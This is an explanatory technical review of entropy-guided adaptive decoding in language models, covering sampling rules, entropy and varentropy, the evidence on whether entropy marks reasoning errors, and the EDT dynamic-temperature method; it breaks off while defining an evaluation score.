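# Entropy-guided adaptive decoding and whether it makes language models more accurate

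## How a language model chooses a token, and what entropy and varentropy measure

Entropy-guided adaptive decoding is a family of methods for generating text with a language model. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and decoding is the procedure that uses those probabilities to choose a token. Ordinary decoding applies the same rule at every step. An adaptive method first measures how spread out the probabilities are, usually by their entropy, and does something different when the spread is large. The aim is to get more correct answers, mostly in mathematics, code and factual questions. This assumes that entropy is linked to error, which has to be shown because entropy is calculated from the probabilities alone, without checking whether the answer is correct.

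### From raw scores to a token

At each step the network outputs one raw score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. A number called the temperature, T, divides the scores beforehand, so that token i with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

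Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and a toy model has a vocabulary of five cities. The scores below are invented, and a wrong city has the highest score.

| Token | Raw score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3 | 0.865 | 0.636 | 0.429 |
| Canberra | 2 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.260 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Perth | 0 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.096 |
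| Brisbane | −1 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.058 |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the top token and raising it flattens the distribution, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is Sydney here. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it picks Canberra a little under a quarter of the time.

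Sampling from the full distribution can produce incoherent text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together drawn too often. The usual remedy is to cut off the tail and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens; with k = 2, it keeps Sydney and Canberra, with rescaled probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, that set also includes Melbourne, because the top two cities total only 0.87. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. A fraction of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.064, which keeps the same three cities.

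Unlike top-k, top-p and min-p already adapt to the shape of the distribution. Holtzman and colleagues objected that a small fixed k excludes reasonable words when many would fit, while a large one admits inappropriate words when only a few would. Min-p improves on top-p at high temperatures. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off at "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, but at a temperature of 3 this drops to 34.4%. At that temperature, top-p still admits "water" and "moisture", whereas min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

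Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, set the cutoff at the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. For the Australian example at T = 1, that sum is 0.47, and only Sydney meets the cutoff. These rules all keep the model's ranking, so none can put Canberra ahead of Sydney.

### Surprisal, entropy and varentropy

The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the token's probability. It is zero when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At T = 1, Sydney has a surprisal of 0.45 nats, Canberra 1.45 and Brisbane 4.45.

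Token entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of tokens. That maximum is 1.61 nats for five tokens and about 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000. The Australian distribution has an entropy of 1.00 nats at T = 1.

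Varentropy is the variance of the surprisal around that average:

V = Σ p (−log p − H)².

*Analysis and applications of the residual varentropy of random lifetimes* (2020) gives varentropy for three outcomes in the equivalent form Σ p (log p)² − H², which is more convenient in code because a program can compute both sums in one pass. The Australian distribution has a varentropy of 0.75.

Two cases show why a designer might want both numbers. In the first, two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Both have a surprisal of 0.69, so the entropy is 0.69 nats and the varentropy is zero. In the second, one token has a probability of 0.9 and 100 others share the remaining 0.1 evenly. The favourite has a surprisal of 0.11 and each of the others 6.91, so the entropy is 0.79 nats and the varentropy is 4.2. The second case is more uncertain if measured by entropy alone, even though greedy decoding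 would pick a token with a probability of 0.9 there and only 0.5 in the first. Varentropy separates the two cases, but the top-token probability would do so just as well and takes less computation.

Varentropy depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not on their meanings. It is zero when the model is certain and when all possible tokens are equally likely, whether there are two or 100,000. Two contradictory continuations with probability 0.5 each therefore have zero varentropy. In *entropix*, an open-source sampler that reacts to both entropy and varentropy, xjdr-alt describes high varentropy as a sign that the model is considering "vastly different futures", but varentropy is also high when the model has one favourite token and a long tail of near-synonyms.

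An entropy value also depends on where in the pipeline the program measures it. In the Australian example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the entropy from 0.46 to 1.39 nats, and top-p truncation at 0.9 lowers the value at T = 1 from 1.00 to 0.83. A threshold tuned at one setting therefore does not carry over to another.

*Entropic-Time Inference* (2026) points out that computing exact entropy requires a pass over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more at every step, and instead uses an estimate from only the highest-scoring tokens, which is a lower bound. Users of commercial models often have to use an estimate, because vendors return log-probabilities and not raw scores. Entropies computed from these can be much too low, although *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) describes them as probably slight underestimates. For the 0.9 favourite, a program that gets only the five most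 probable tokens and rescales them would compute an entropy of 0.03 nats instead of 0.79, and a varentropy of 0.2 instead of 4.2.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B generated at a temperature of 1 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which puts it in the most uncertain fifth. The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", and those with the lowest tended to finish a word or expression already begun.

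### What makes entropy high

The most harmless cause of high entropy is variation in wording. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a measure computed over strings of tokens treats these as three different answers. To compute their alternative, semantic entropy, they sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups.

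A choice between valid routes has the same effect, as when a proof can begin with either of two lemmas, or a solution can either set up an equation or try small cases first. The remaining cause is missing knowledge, where the candidates are conflicting factual claims and the model has no good basis for ranking one above the others.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, give an example in which a harmless choice of word has higher entropy than a mistake. A model tracking football players who swap positions began its last sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252, against 0.222 for "After" and 0.173 for "Now". All three lead to the same conclusion. The model had made its mistake earlier, when it wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder. It gave "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word, "right", 0.222.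 The three sentence openings alone contribute almost 1.0 nat of entropy, and the two midfield positions about 0.53. A scheme that intervenes when entropy exceeds a threshold between those values would act on the opening word and miss the mistake.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, make this mixture exact. They divide the vocabulary into scaffolding, meaning connectives and formatting, and content, meaning everything else. If s is the total probability of the scaffolding tokens, the entropy splits without remainder into

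H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C.

H_b(s) is the entropy of the choice between scaffolding and content, H_S is the entropy among the scaffolding tokens, and H_C is the entropy among the content tokens. Suppose the next token has an even chance of being a connective, four connectives are equally likely, and only one content token is possible. The total entropy is 0.69 + 0.69 + 0 = 1.39 nats, even though there is no uncertainty about the content. A position where two contradictory numbers are equally likely has an entropy of 0.69 nats, half as much.

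Papamichalis and Ruane found that scaffolding made up 26 to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions in the mathematics-trained and distilled models they measured, compared with 0 to 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia. A connective such as "wait" can still send a solution in another direction, and in a distilled reasoning model they found that the choice of connective carried information about the content that followed.

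A model's uncertainty about the next token is called aleatoric when it exists because several continuations are valid, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so any uncertainty there is epistemic. "Vänern is" has many, so even an infinitely large model with unlimited training data would spread its probability over them.

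To tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in ordinary text, Ahdritz and colleagues ran a small and a much larger model on the same passage. They counted the uncertainty as epistemic where the small model was uncertain and the large one was confident. This method wrongly labels uncertainty as aleatoric when the large model lacks the knowledge too. A simple classifier using the small model's internal activations could predict these labels well, even among positions with nearly the same entropy, so the activations contain some information about the kind of uncertainty beyond what entropy measures.

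Token entropy alone cannot distinguish uncertainty between contradictory tokens from uncertainty between compatible ones. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) compare a model that splits its probability between "699" and "499" in the middle of a price with one that splits it between "an" and "the". If the probabilities are the same in both cases, so is the entropy. Their method adds a score for how much the candidate tokens contradict each other, and gives little weight to uncertainty between tokens that don't.

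A model can also have low entropy when it doesn't know the answer, and no entropy threshold will catch that. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a question on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, so the semantic entropy was zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but not errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

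### Measuring whether answers are right

Papers on decoding report accuracy in several ways, and a scheme can gain on one measure and lose on another. The pass rate is the share of all sampled solutions that are correct. Maj@k, also written cons@k, is the share of problems for which the most common answer among k samples is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

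Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave pass@k its standard estimator. For each problem one draws n samples, at least k of them, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The average over all problems is pass@k. With 2 correct samples out of 10, the estimate for k = 5 is 0.78. The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.67 and is biased.

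Chen and colleagues also note that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle pick the best of the k samples. This is realistic for code with a full set of unit tests, but not for most other work. Pass@k also tends to benefit from more varied samples. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A scheme that adds randomness may therefore raise pass@k without making any single answer more reliable.

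A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. The common summary measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration and accuracy don't always improve together. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration got worse in neural networks even as their classification error fell. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that rescaling a classifier's scores with a single temperature improves its calibration without changing its accuracy.

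AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a signal such as entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. For entropy, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.691 for entropy over token sequences and 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Both figures are for whole answers, so they do not show how well the entropy at a single token identifies the step where a solution went wrong.

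### More certain, and no more correct

In the Australian example, lowering the temperature makes the model more certain but its sampled answers less accurate. When the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, the entropy falls from 1.00 to 0.46 nats and the probability of Sydney rises from 0.64 to 0.86. The pass rate over many samples drops from 23% to 12%, and the chance that ten independent samples include Canberra at least once drops from 93% to 71%. Greedy decoding wrongly chooses Sydney at both temperatures. A majority vote doesn't help at either temperature, because it becomes more likely to choose Sydney as the number of samples grows.

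If we swap the scores of Sydney and Canberra, the same change of temperature raises the pass rate from 64% to 86%, while the entropy values are the same as before the swap. Whether a fall in entropy improves accuracy depends on which token has the highest score, which the entropy formula doesn't take into account.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tracked token entropy at each step of two Qwen models' long solutions to AIME 2024 problems, and found that it declined at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. This is partly because entropy describes the choice of a single token, while correctness is a property of the complete solution, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) stresses. A model that makes an early error can still be very confident in the tokens that follow.

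Designers have nevertheless built many schemes that respond to high entropy in three broad ways. Some change how random the choice is, by raising or lowering the temperature or by truncating more or less of the distribution. Others branch, continuing the partial text in several ways and keeping one. In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon allocate this search according to the model's uncertainty. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025) samples more trial continuations the less confident the model is, which takes extra computation. A third group adds reasoning, for instance by inserting a token that prompts the model to pause and reconsider, as entropix does in one of its modes.

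Extra samples and extra reasoning can raise accuracy no matter where a scheme adds them, and a well-chosen fixed temperature can beat a badly chosen one. A fair comparison therefore gives entropy-guided and ordinary decoding the same model and the same amount of computation, and tunes both with equal care. It can then test whether reacting to entropy produces more correct answers or only more confident ones.

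## Does high entropy mark the places where a model goes wrong?

A scheme that acts when entropy is high can only correct mistakes that happen where entropy is high. Researchers usually justify such schemes with evidence that entropy predicts errors, but "predicts errors" can mean three things. Entropy may predict which problems are hard for a model, which helps in deciding how many solutions to sample. It may predict which of several solutions to the same problem are wrong, which helps in choosing among them. Or it may predict which token in a solution is the mistake. Schemes that change the temperature, branch or add reasoning at a particular token depend on this third claim, which has the weakest evidence.

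### Predicting which problems are hard

*EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 solutions per problem from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a Harvard-MIT tournament), graduate-level science questions and programming. It measured each solution's peak entropy by computing the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens at every position and averaging the highest 0.1% of these values, or about ten values in a solution of 10,000 tokens. Peak entropy tended to be higher on problems with lower pass rates. The correlation was −0.547, so peak entropy accounts for about 30% of the variation in pass rates.

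All 32 solutions to a problem share the same pass rate, so the correlation could be just as strong if right and wrong solutions to each problem had identical entropy peaks. Pooling five benchmarks may also inflate the correlation. If the science questions produced higher peaks and lower pass rates than the programming tasks, the two measures would correlate across the pool even if they were unrelated within each subject.

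A signal that applies to whole problems is enough for giving hard problems more samples, as EAGER does. EAGER also branches at individual high-entropy tokens, and the correlation is not evidence that this helps.

### Predicting which solutions fail

Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem rules out problem difficulty as the cause of any difference in entropy. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *REWIND*, using 20 solutions sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark. The model produced both right and wrong solutions to 463 problems. The wrong solutions had a higher mean token entropy on 88% of these problems, and the median increase was 84%.

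Sorting individual solutions into right and wrong is harder. Mean entropy separated them with an AUROC of 0.746, while the highest entropy in each solution gave only 0.677. Both figures pool all the problems, so some of the separation still comes from difficulty. The weaker result for peaks is a problem for triggers, which react to peaks. The peak averaged 3.15 nats in right solutions, equivalent to an even choice among 23 tokens, and 3.79 nats in wrong ones. A trigger with a threshold near 0.672 nats, the cutoff for the most uncertain fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B, would probably fire at least once in almost every solution, right or wrong.

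Ding and colleagues also grouped the problems by how often the model solved them. The model's wrong solutions had high entropy on problems it usually solved, but lower entropy on problems it rarely or never solved. Entropy is therefore weakest as a warning of errors on the problems where the model fails most.

Studies disagree on whether entropy falls faster in right solutions than in wrong ones. *ERR+* (2026) compared running averages of entropy in the two groups, pooled over 16 problems, and reported a sharper decline in right solutions. In the study of two Qwen models on AIME 2024 described earlier, entropy declined at similar rates in both. The average level of entropy has better support as a sign of failure than its trend does.

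*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that disagreement between two models predicted failure better than entropy did, both on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It averaged entropy over the 100 most uncertain tokens in each solution and averaged disagreement in the same way.

The token that matters is much easier to find in short factual answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measured entropy at each position while Llama-3.1 8B answered trivia questions with greedy decoding. Entropy was highest at the first token of the answer, where it predicted correctness nearly as well as the average over the whole answer did. Entropy at the second and third tokens was a much worse predictor. An answer such as a person's name is only a few tokens long, and its first token largely determines the rest, so predicting a wrong answer is almost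 the same task as finding the wrong token. A designer working on factual questions can therefore measure entropy at that one position, but in a mathematical solution of several thousand tokens, nobody knows in advance which position to measure.

In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on answers labelled right or wrong. It combined each answer's average entropy with its largest entropy spikes, because a single spike can indicate a false statement in an otherwise confident answer. The detector was more accurate than average entropy alone, but it needs hundreds to thousands of labelled answers from the model being checked.

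### Predicting which token is the mistake

Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025) give the most direct figure in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, which presents a method that branches when entropy exceeds a threshold. They looked at 50 places where entropy spiked and found that 39 led to a flawed reasoning step (78%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 87%).

To interpret this count, we also need to know how often steps without an entropy spike are flawed. If 10% of those steps are flawed, a flaw is nearly eight times as likely at a step with a spike, but if 70% are flawed, it is only slightly more likely. A high rate is quite possible for a weak model, because many later steps inherit an early mistake. Li and colleagues illustrate their observation with Llama-3.2-1B, which answered only 30% of their Level I finance exam questions correctly with ordinary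 decoding. In the main text, they don't report a count for steps without a spike or explain how they judged a step to be flawed.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) divided solutions into segments and found that entropy rose where the reasoning first failed. Invalid segments had higher average entropy than valid ones (p < 0.001), but a difference in averages doesn't establish how many invalid segments an entropy threshold would catch. The entropies of the invalid segments had a long tail, so a few very uncertain segments may account for much of the difference.

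*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) comes closest to testing the claim about tokens. On seven tasks that require a long chain of similar steps, it compared right and wrong predictions at the positions where the most common types of error occur. In 100 samples per task, the wrong predictions had higher entropy on average. This is good evidence that mistakes of a known type, at a known kind of position, tend to be uncertain, but an entropy trigger has to work without information about the type or position.

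*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives one example of the ideal case for a trigger, where a model wrote "x-2=e" and the wrong token, "e", had high entropy. *FoE* (2026) proposes that new errors are most likely when entropy across a window of neighbouring tokens both has a high average and fluctuates strongly. This fluctuation is the variance of entropy from one position to the next, which is different from varentropy, a property of the distribution at a single position.

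Ding and colleagues also had no labels for the first wrong token, so they tested how useful different locations were as places to regenerate from. Their method cuts a solution at some point, regenerates the rest, and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. The baseline cut only at random positions and solved 72.6% of MATH500. They then added one more cut per block of text and varied its position.

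| Position of the extra cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra cut | 72.6% |
| Random punctuation mark or line break | 73.2% |
| Highest entropy | 74.2% |
| Random position in the few tokens up to the peak | 75.2% |
| Largest rise in entropy in those tokens | 77.6% |

In the last three rows, the program moved the cut back to a nearby punctuation mark or line break. Cutting at the entropy peak was only one point better than cutting at a random punctuation mark, which is within the variation between runs (the standard deviation was about two points for the baseline and 1.6 for the best method). Cutting just before the peak, where entropy rose most, gave the larger gain. High entropy seems to be better at locating the general area for a useful restart than the exact token. Final accuracy can't show whether that area contains the mistake.

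### Forks

High-entropy tokens may instead matter because the choice made there can send the reasoning in another direction. Wang and colleagues call these tokens forks. To test the idea, they changed the temperature only at tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats, leaving it at 1 elsewhere, and then did the reverse. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the uncertain tokens worked far better than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense.

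They found a similar contrast in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from whether its final answers are correct. Updating Qwen3-8B on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens worked about as well as updating it on all of them. For Qwen3-32B, it raised the AIME 2025 score by 11 points over updating on all tokens. Training on only the other four fifths gave much worse results.

These experiments show that high-entropy tokens influence the result, but not that the tokens are mistakes, since several next tokens can be good at the same point. The temperature test is slight evidence that they are not mistakes. If the model mostly went wrong at these tokens by sampling an improbable one, lowering the temperature there should have helped, but it made results worse.

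A more direct way to find forks is to replace a token, complete the text many times and see whether the final answers change. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) defines a forking token as one whose replacement shifts the distribution of final answers by at least a chosen amount. *Forking Fast* (2026) found that this distribution is stable at almost every position and changes abruptly at a few, sometimes after a single token. Testing this way requires many completions for each token, so designers use entropy as a substitute that takes less computation.

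High entropy is an imprecise marker of planning tokens because it catches most of them but also many other tokens. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens by their function in the solution. Most were among the most uncertain 30% of tokens, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, planning words made up 15.8% of tokens at entropy spikes, about eight times their 1.9% share of all tokens, but most spikes were still on other words.

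The choice of measure also affects which tokens count as uncertain, so two schemes that both target uncertain tokens may act at quite different places. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) selected forks by the model's confidence and got mostly variables, digits and operators, whereas Wang and colleagues had found words such as "however" and "suppose". On AIME 2024, 83% of the forks selected by confidence lay inside or directly after a key reasoning step.

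Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, measured what happens when a model restarts a solution from an uncertain point. For each of two Qwen3 base models, they took 20 problems that the model had solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts, and picked two right and two wrong solutions to each. In every solution, they chose one 32-token passage with high average entropy and one with low average entropy, at similar distances from the start. They cut the solution just before each passage and sampled 64 new continuations. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

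| Model | Original solution | Restart before a low-entropy passage | Restart before a high-entropy passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Right | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Right | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Wrong solutions were more likely to be corrected when continued from an uncertain passage than from a confident one, which supports restarting there, but right solutions were also more likely to become wrong. A scheme that restarts at entropy spikes without knowing whether the solution was right will therefore spoil some correct answers while fixing some wrong ones. When continuations from a confident passage fail, the error may be in that passage or anywhere before it, so the experiment does not show where the original mistake occurred.

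### Harmless spikes

Many entropy spikes occur where no choice would be wrong, such as the choice between "At", "After" and "Now" to open a sentence in the football puzzle described earlier. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives another example, in which entropy flagged the choice between "company" and "company's" as a fork. The direct test for forks, which swaps one candidate for the other and completes the text several times, avoids this error because the final answers stay the same.

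Formatting can also produce high entropy. *TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that branches at high-entropy positions, found that some of these positions were white space, brackets or typesetting commands, where branching rarely produced a different line of reasoning. It therefore uses a list of tokens at which it never branches, whatever their entropy. The list adds almost no overhead and is worth copying, but it cannot deal with words such as "Maybe" or "First", which are sometimes only a matter of style and sometimes begin a new approach.

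### Confident errors

A model can be expected to make few mistakes at low entropy. Entropy (H) is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, so it is at least the surprisal of the most likely one. The most likely token therefore has a probability of at least e^(−H). If the probabilities were calibrated and only one token were right, greedy decoding would be wrong with a probability of at most 1 − e^(−H), which is about 1% at an entropy of 0.01 nats.

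Even then, confident errors could be common in a long solution. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, half the tokens have an entropy below 0.01 nats. At that rate, a solution of 10,000 tokens contains about 5,000 such tokens, and an error rate of one in a thousand among them would produce about five mistakes that no entropy trigger could detect. The bound also requires the model to be well calibrated, which it often isn't.

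In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested calibration on problems where the text determines the right probabilities. In one problem, someone draws blindly from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles. The model should give "red" a probability of 14.7% as the next word, which makes the entropy 0.42 nats. Even the best models they tested were poorly calibrated, and their probabilities shifted with which words the problem used, their order and how common they were. The entropy at the colour word therefore depends partly on which colours the problem mentions and which comes first.

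*Certain but not Probable?* reports a more extreme case. When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both gave "heads" a probability of almost exactly 1. The entropy was below 0.001 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Both models answered "heads" in all ten trials, including the five in which the prompt specified a fair coin. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 answered 4 every time, with a probability of 0.96 when the prompt did not mention fairness. "Heads" is a valid reply, so this is not a wrong answer in the usual sense. But it means that a model can have almost no entropy about an event that is entirely uncertain, and anyone who used the model to simulate coin flips would get bad results without high entropy to warn them.

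*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a related property, entropy calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if the average entropy of the text it generates matches its average surprisal on text written by people. Passing this test would be weak evidence that a trigger will catch the model's errors, because the averages can match while the model is too certain at some tokens and not certain enough at others. A trigger misses the tokens where the model is too certain.

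*HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations, meaning false statements, that models produced even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these hallucinations occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers had low certainty, so raising the certainty threshold for flagging answers would catch more hallucinations but also flag more correct answers. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found that some confident hallucinations recur across different settings and that existing methods for reducing hallucination did little against them. Sampling the answer again is unlikely to help when the model keeps producing the same false statement.

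Confident errors also occur in mathematics. Ding and colleagues inspected the MATH500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still got wrong after their entropy-guided repair. In 33.9% of these failures, or 7.6% of all problems, entropy showed no noticeable spike. The share among all the model's original failures is probably lower, because the repair had already removed some of the errors detectable from entropy.

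Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they cut wrong solutions before a confident passage and restarted them. The new continuations largely repeated the old text and reached the right answer only 3% to 7% of the time. But when they inserted a short prompt to reconsider at the start of the confident passage, in a second experiment on newly sampled wrong solutions, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 25.8% for the smaller model and from 10.5% to 17.4% for the larger one. An entropy trigger would not have intervened at any of these places, so intervening only at high entropy misses some recoverable errors. The experiment has no matching result for the same prompt at uncertain passages, so it does not show which location is better.

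Catching confident errors requires information beyond the output probabilities. One candidate is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares a probe with six output measures, including peak entropy, mean entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities. It focuses on errors that the probe detects but confidence misses. This fits the finding by Ahdritz and colleagues that activations contain information about uncertainty that entropy lacks. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

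### What a trigger can catch

Suppose a trigger fires when entropy exceeds 0.6 nats, and someone checks 1,000 steps from a model's solutions, 100 of which contain a mistake. The counts below are invented, but each kind of step appears above or in the previous section.

| Kind of step | Example | Steps | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake with high entropy | "e" in "x-2=e" | 60 | Fires | Hit |
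| Mistake with low entropy | "left" for "right" in the football puzzle | 40 | Silent | Miss |
| Sound step, several wordings | "company" or "company's" | 110 | Fires | False alarm |
| Sound step, several valid routes | Which of two lemmas to begin with | 40 | Fires | False alarm |
| Sound step, one likely continuation | Finishing a word | 750 | Silent | Correctly left alone |

The trigger fires at 210 steps, and 60 of those are mistakes (29%). Of the 790 steps where it doesn't fire, 40 are mistakes (5%). Mistakes are therefore more than five times as likely where the trigger fires, so a paper could truthfully report that entropy predicts errors. But most of the alarms are false, and the trigger misses 40% of the mistakes.

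A list of tokens to ignore could at best remove the 110 alarms about wording, which would raise the share of correct alarms from 29% to 60% but would not catch any more mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 nats would catch "left", which had an entropy of about 0.53, along with many more harmless choices. No practical threshold would catch a mistake to which the model assigns a probability close to 1.

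Even when a spike marks a mistake, the method still has to correct it. In the other 66.1% of the failures that Ding and colleagues inspected, their method had found a spike and generated a new continuation, but the answer was still wrong. A better trigger also can't raise accuracy by itself. If a scheme responds to a spike by drawing the next token again from the same distribution, the expected pass rate stays the same, however well the spike marks the mistake. To improve on ordinary sampling, the scheme has to change the probabilities, add text that changes later probabilities, or generate several continuations and have some way of choosing the right one.

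## Setting the temperature from entropy

The easiest way to change the probabilities at a step is to change the temperature. In *EDT*, Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024) proposed setting the temperature from the entropy at every token, a method they call entropy-based dynamic temperature. They reasoned that a high temperature can add variety with little harm when entropy is high, because the model is unlikely to choose well anyway, but that the model should keep to its first choice when entropy is low, because that choice is usually right.

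### The EDT rule

For each token, the program

1. computes the probabilities from the raw scores as usual, and then their entropy H;
2. sets the temperature to T = T₀ × 0.8^(θ/H);
3. divides the raw scores by T and computes the probabilities again;
4. samples the token from the new probabilities.

The designer chooses T₀ and θ. T₀ is the ceiling that T approaches as entropy grows. θ determines how low the entropy must be before T drops much. T is half of T₀ when H is about 0.32 × θ. Replacing the 0.8 with another number between 0 and 1 has the same effect as rescaling θ, so it is not really a third setting.

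Zhang and colleagues suggest T₀ = 0.6 and θ = 0.1 as a starting point, which gives these temperatures:

| Entropy H (nats) | θ/H | 0.8^(θ/H) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.989 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.978 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.475 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.107 | 0.06 |

T never exceeds T₀, so the rule mainly lowers the temperature at low-entropy steps and keeps it close to T₀ at high-entropy ones. In the Australian example, the entropy is 1.00 nats and EDT sets T to 0.587. Canberra then has a probability of 14.9%, compared with 15.3% at a fixed temperature of 0.6.

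Cooling makes more difference when one token has nearly all the probability. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has 0.01. Sampling at a fixed temperature of 0.6 picks the second token about once in 2,100 steps, and EDT picks it about once in 90,000. Over 1,000 such steps, the chance of picking it at least once is 38% at the fixed temperature and 1% with EDT. The lower chance improves accuracy if the top token is right at every step.

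However, top-p truncation at 0.95 already prevents those slips, because it keeps only the top token at such steps. Applied after a temperature of 0.6, top-p can keep more than one token only where the original entropy was above about 0.42 nats, and EDT's temperature there is between 0.57 and 0.60. With this top-p setting and the suggested starting values, EDT is therefore almost the same as a fixed temperature. It needs a much larger θ to behave differently.

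### What the original experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B separately for four tasks: summarising news articles (XLSum), answering questions in a conversation (QuAC), answering search queries (MS MARCO) and translating English into Chinese (WMT19). They used 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each task. They scored quality by overlap with a reference text, using BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for the other tasks. They measured diversity with self-BLEU, the overlap among a model's outputs, which is lower when outputs vary more.

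They combined the two in a score called EDA, the distance from an ideal point with the best quality and no overlap between outputs:

EDA = 100 × √[((Q − q)/Q)² + ω²(d/D)²].

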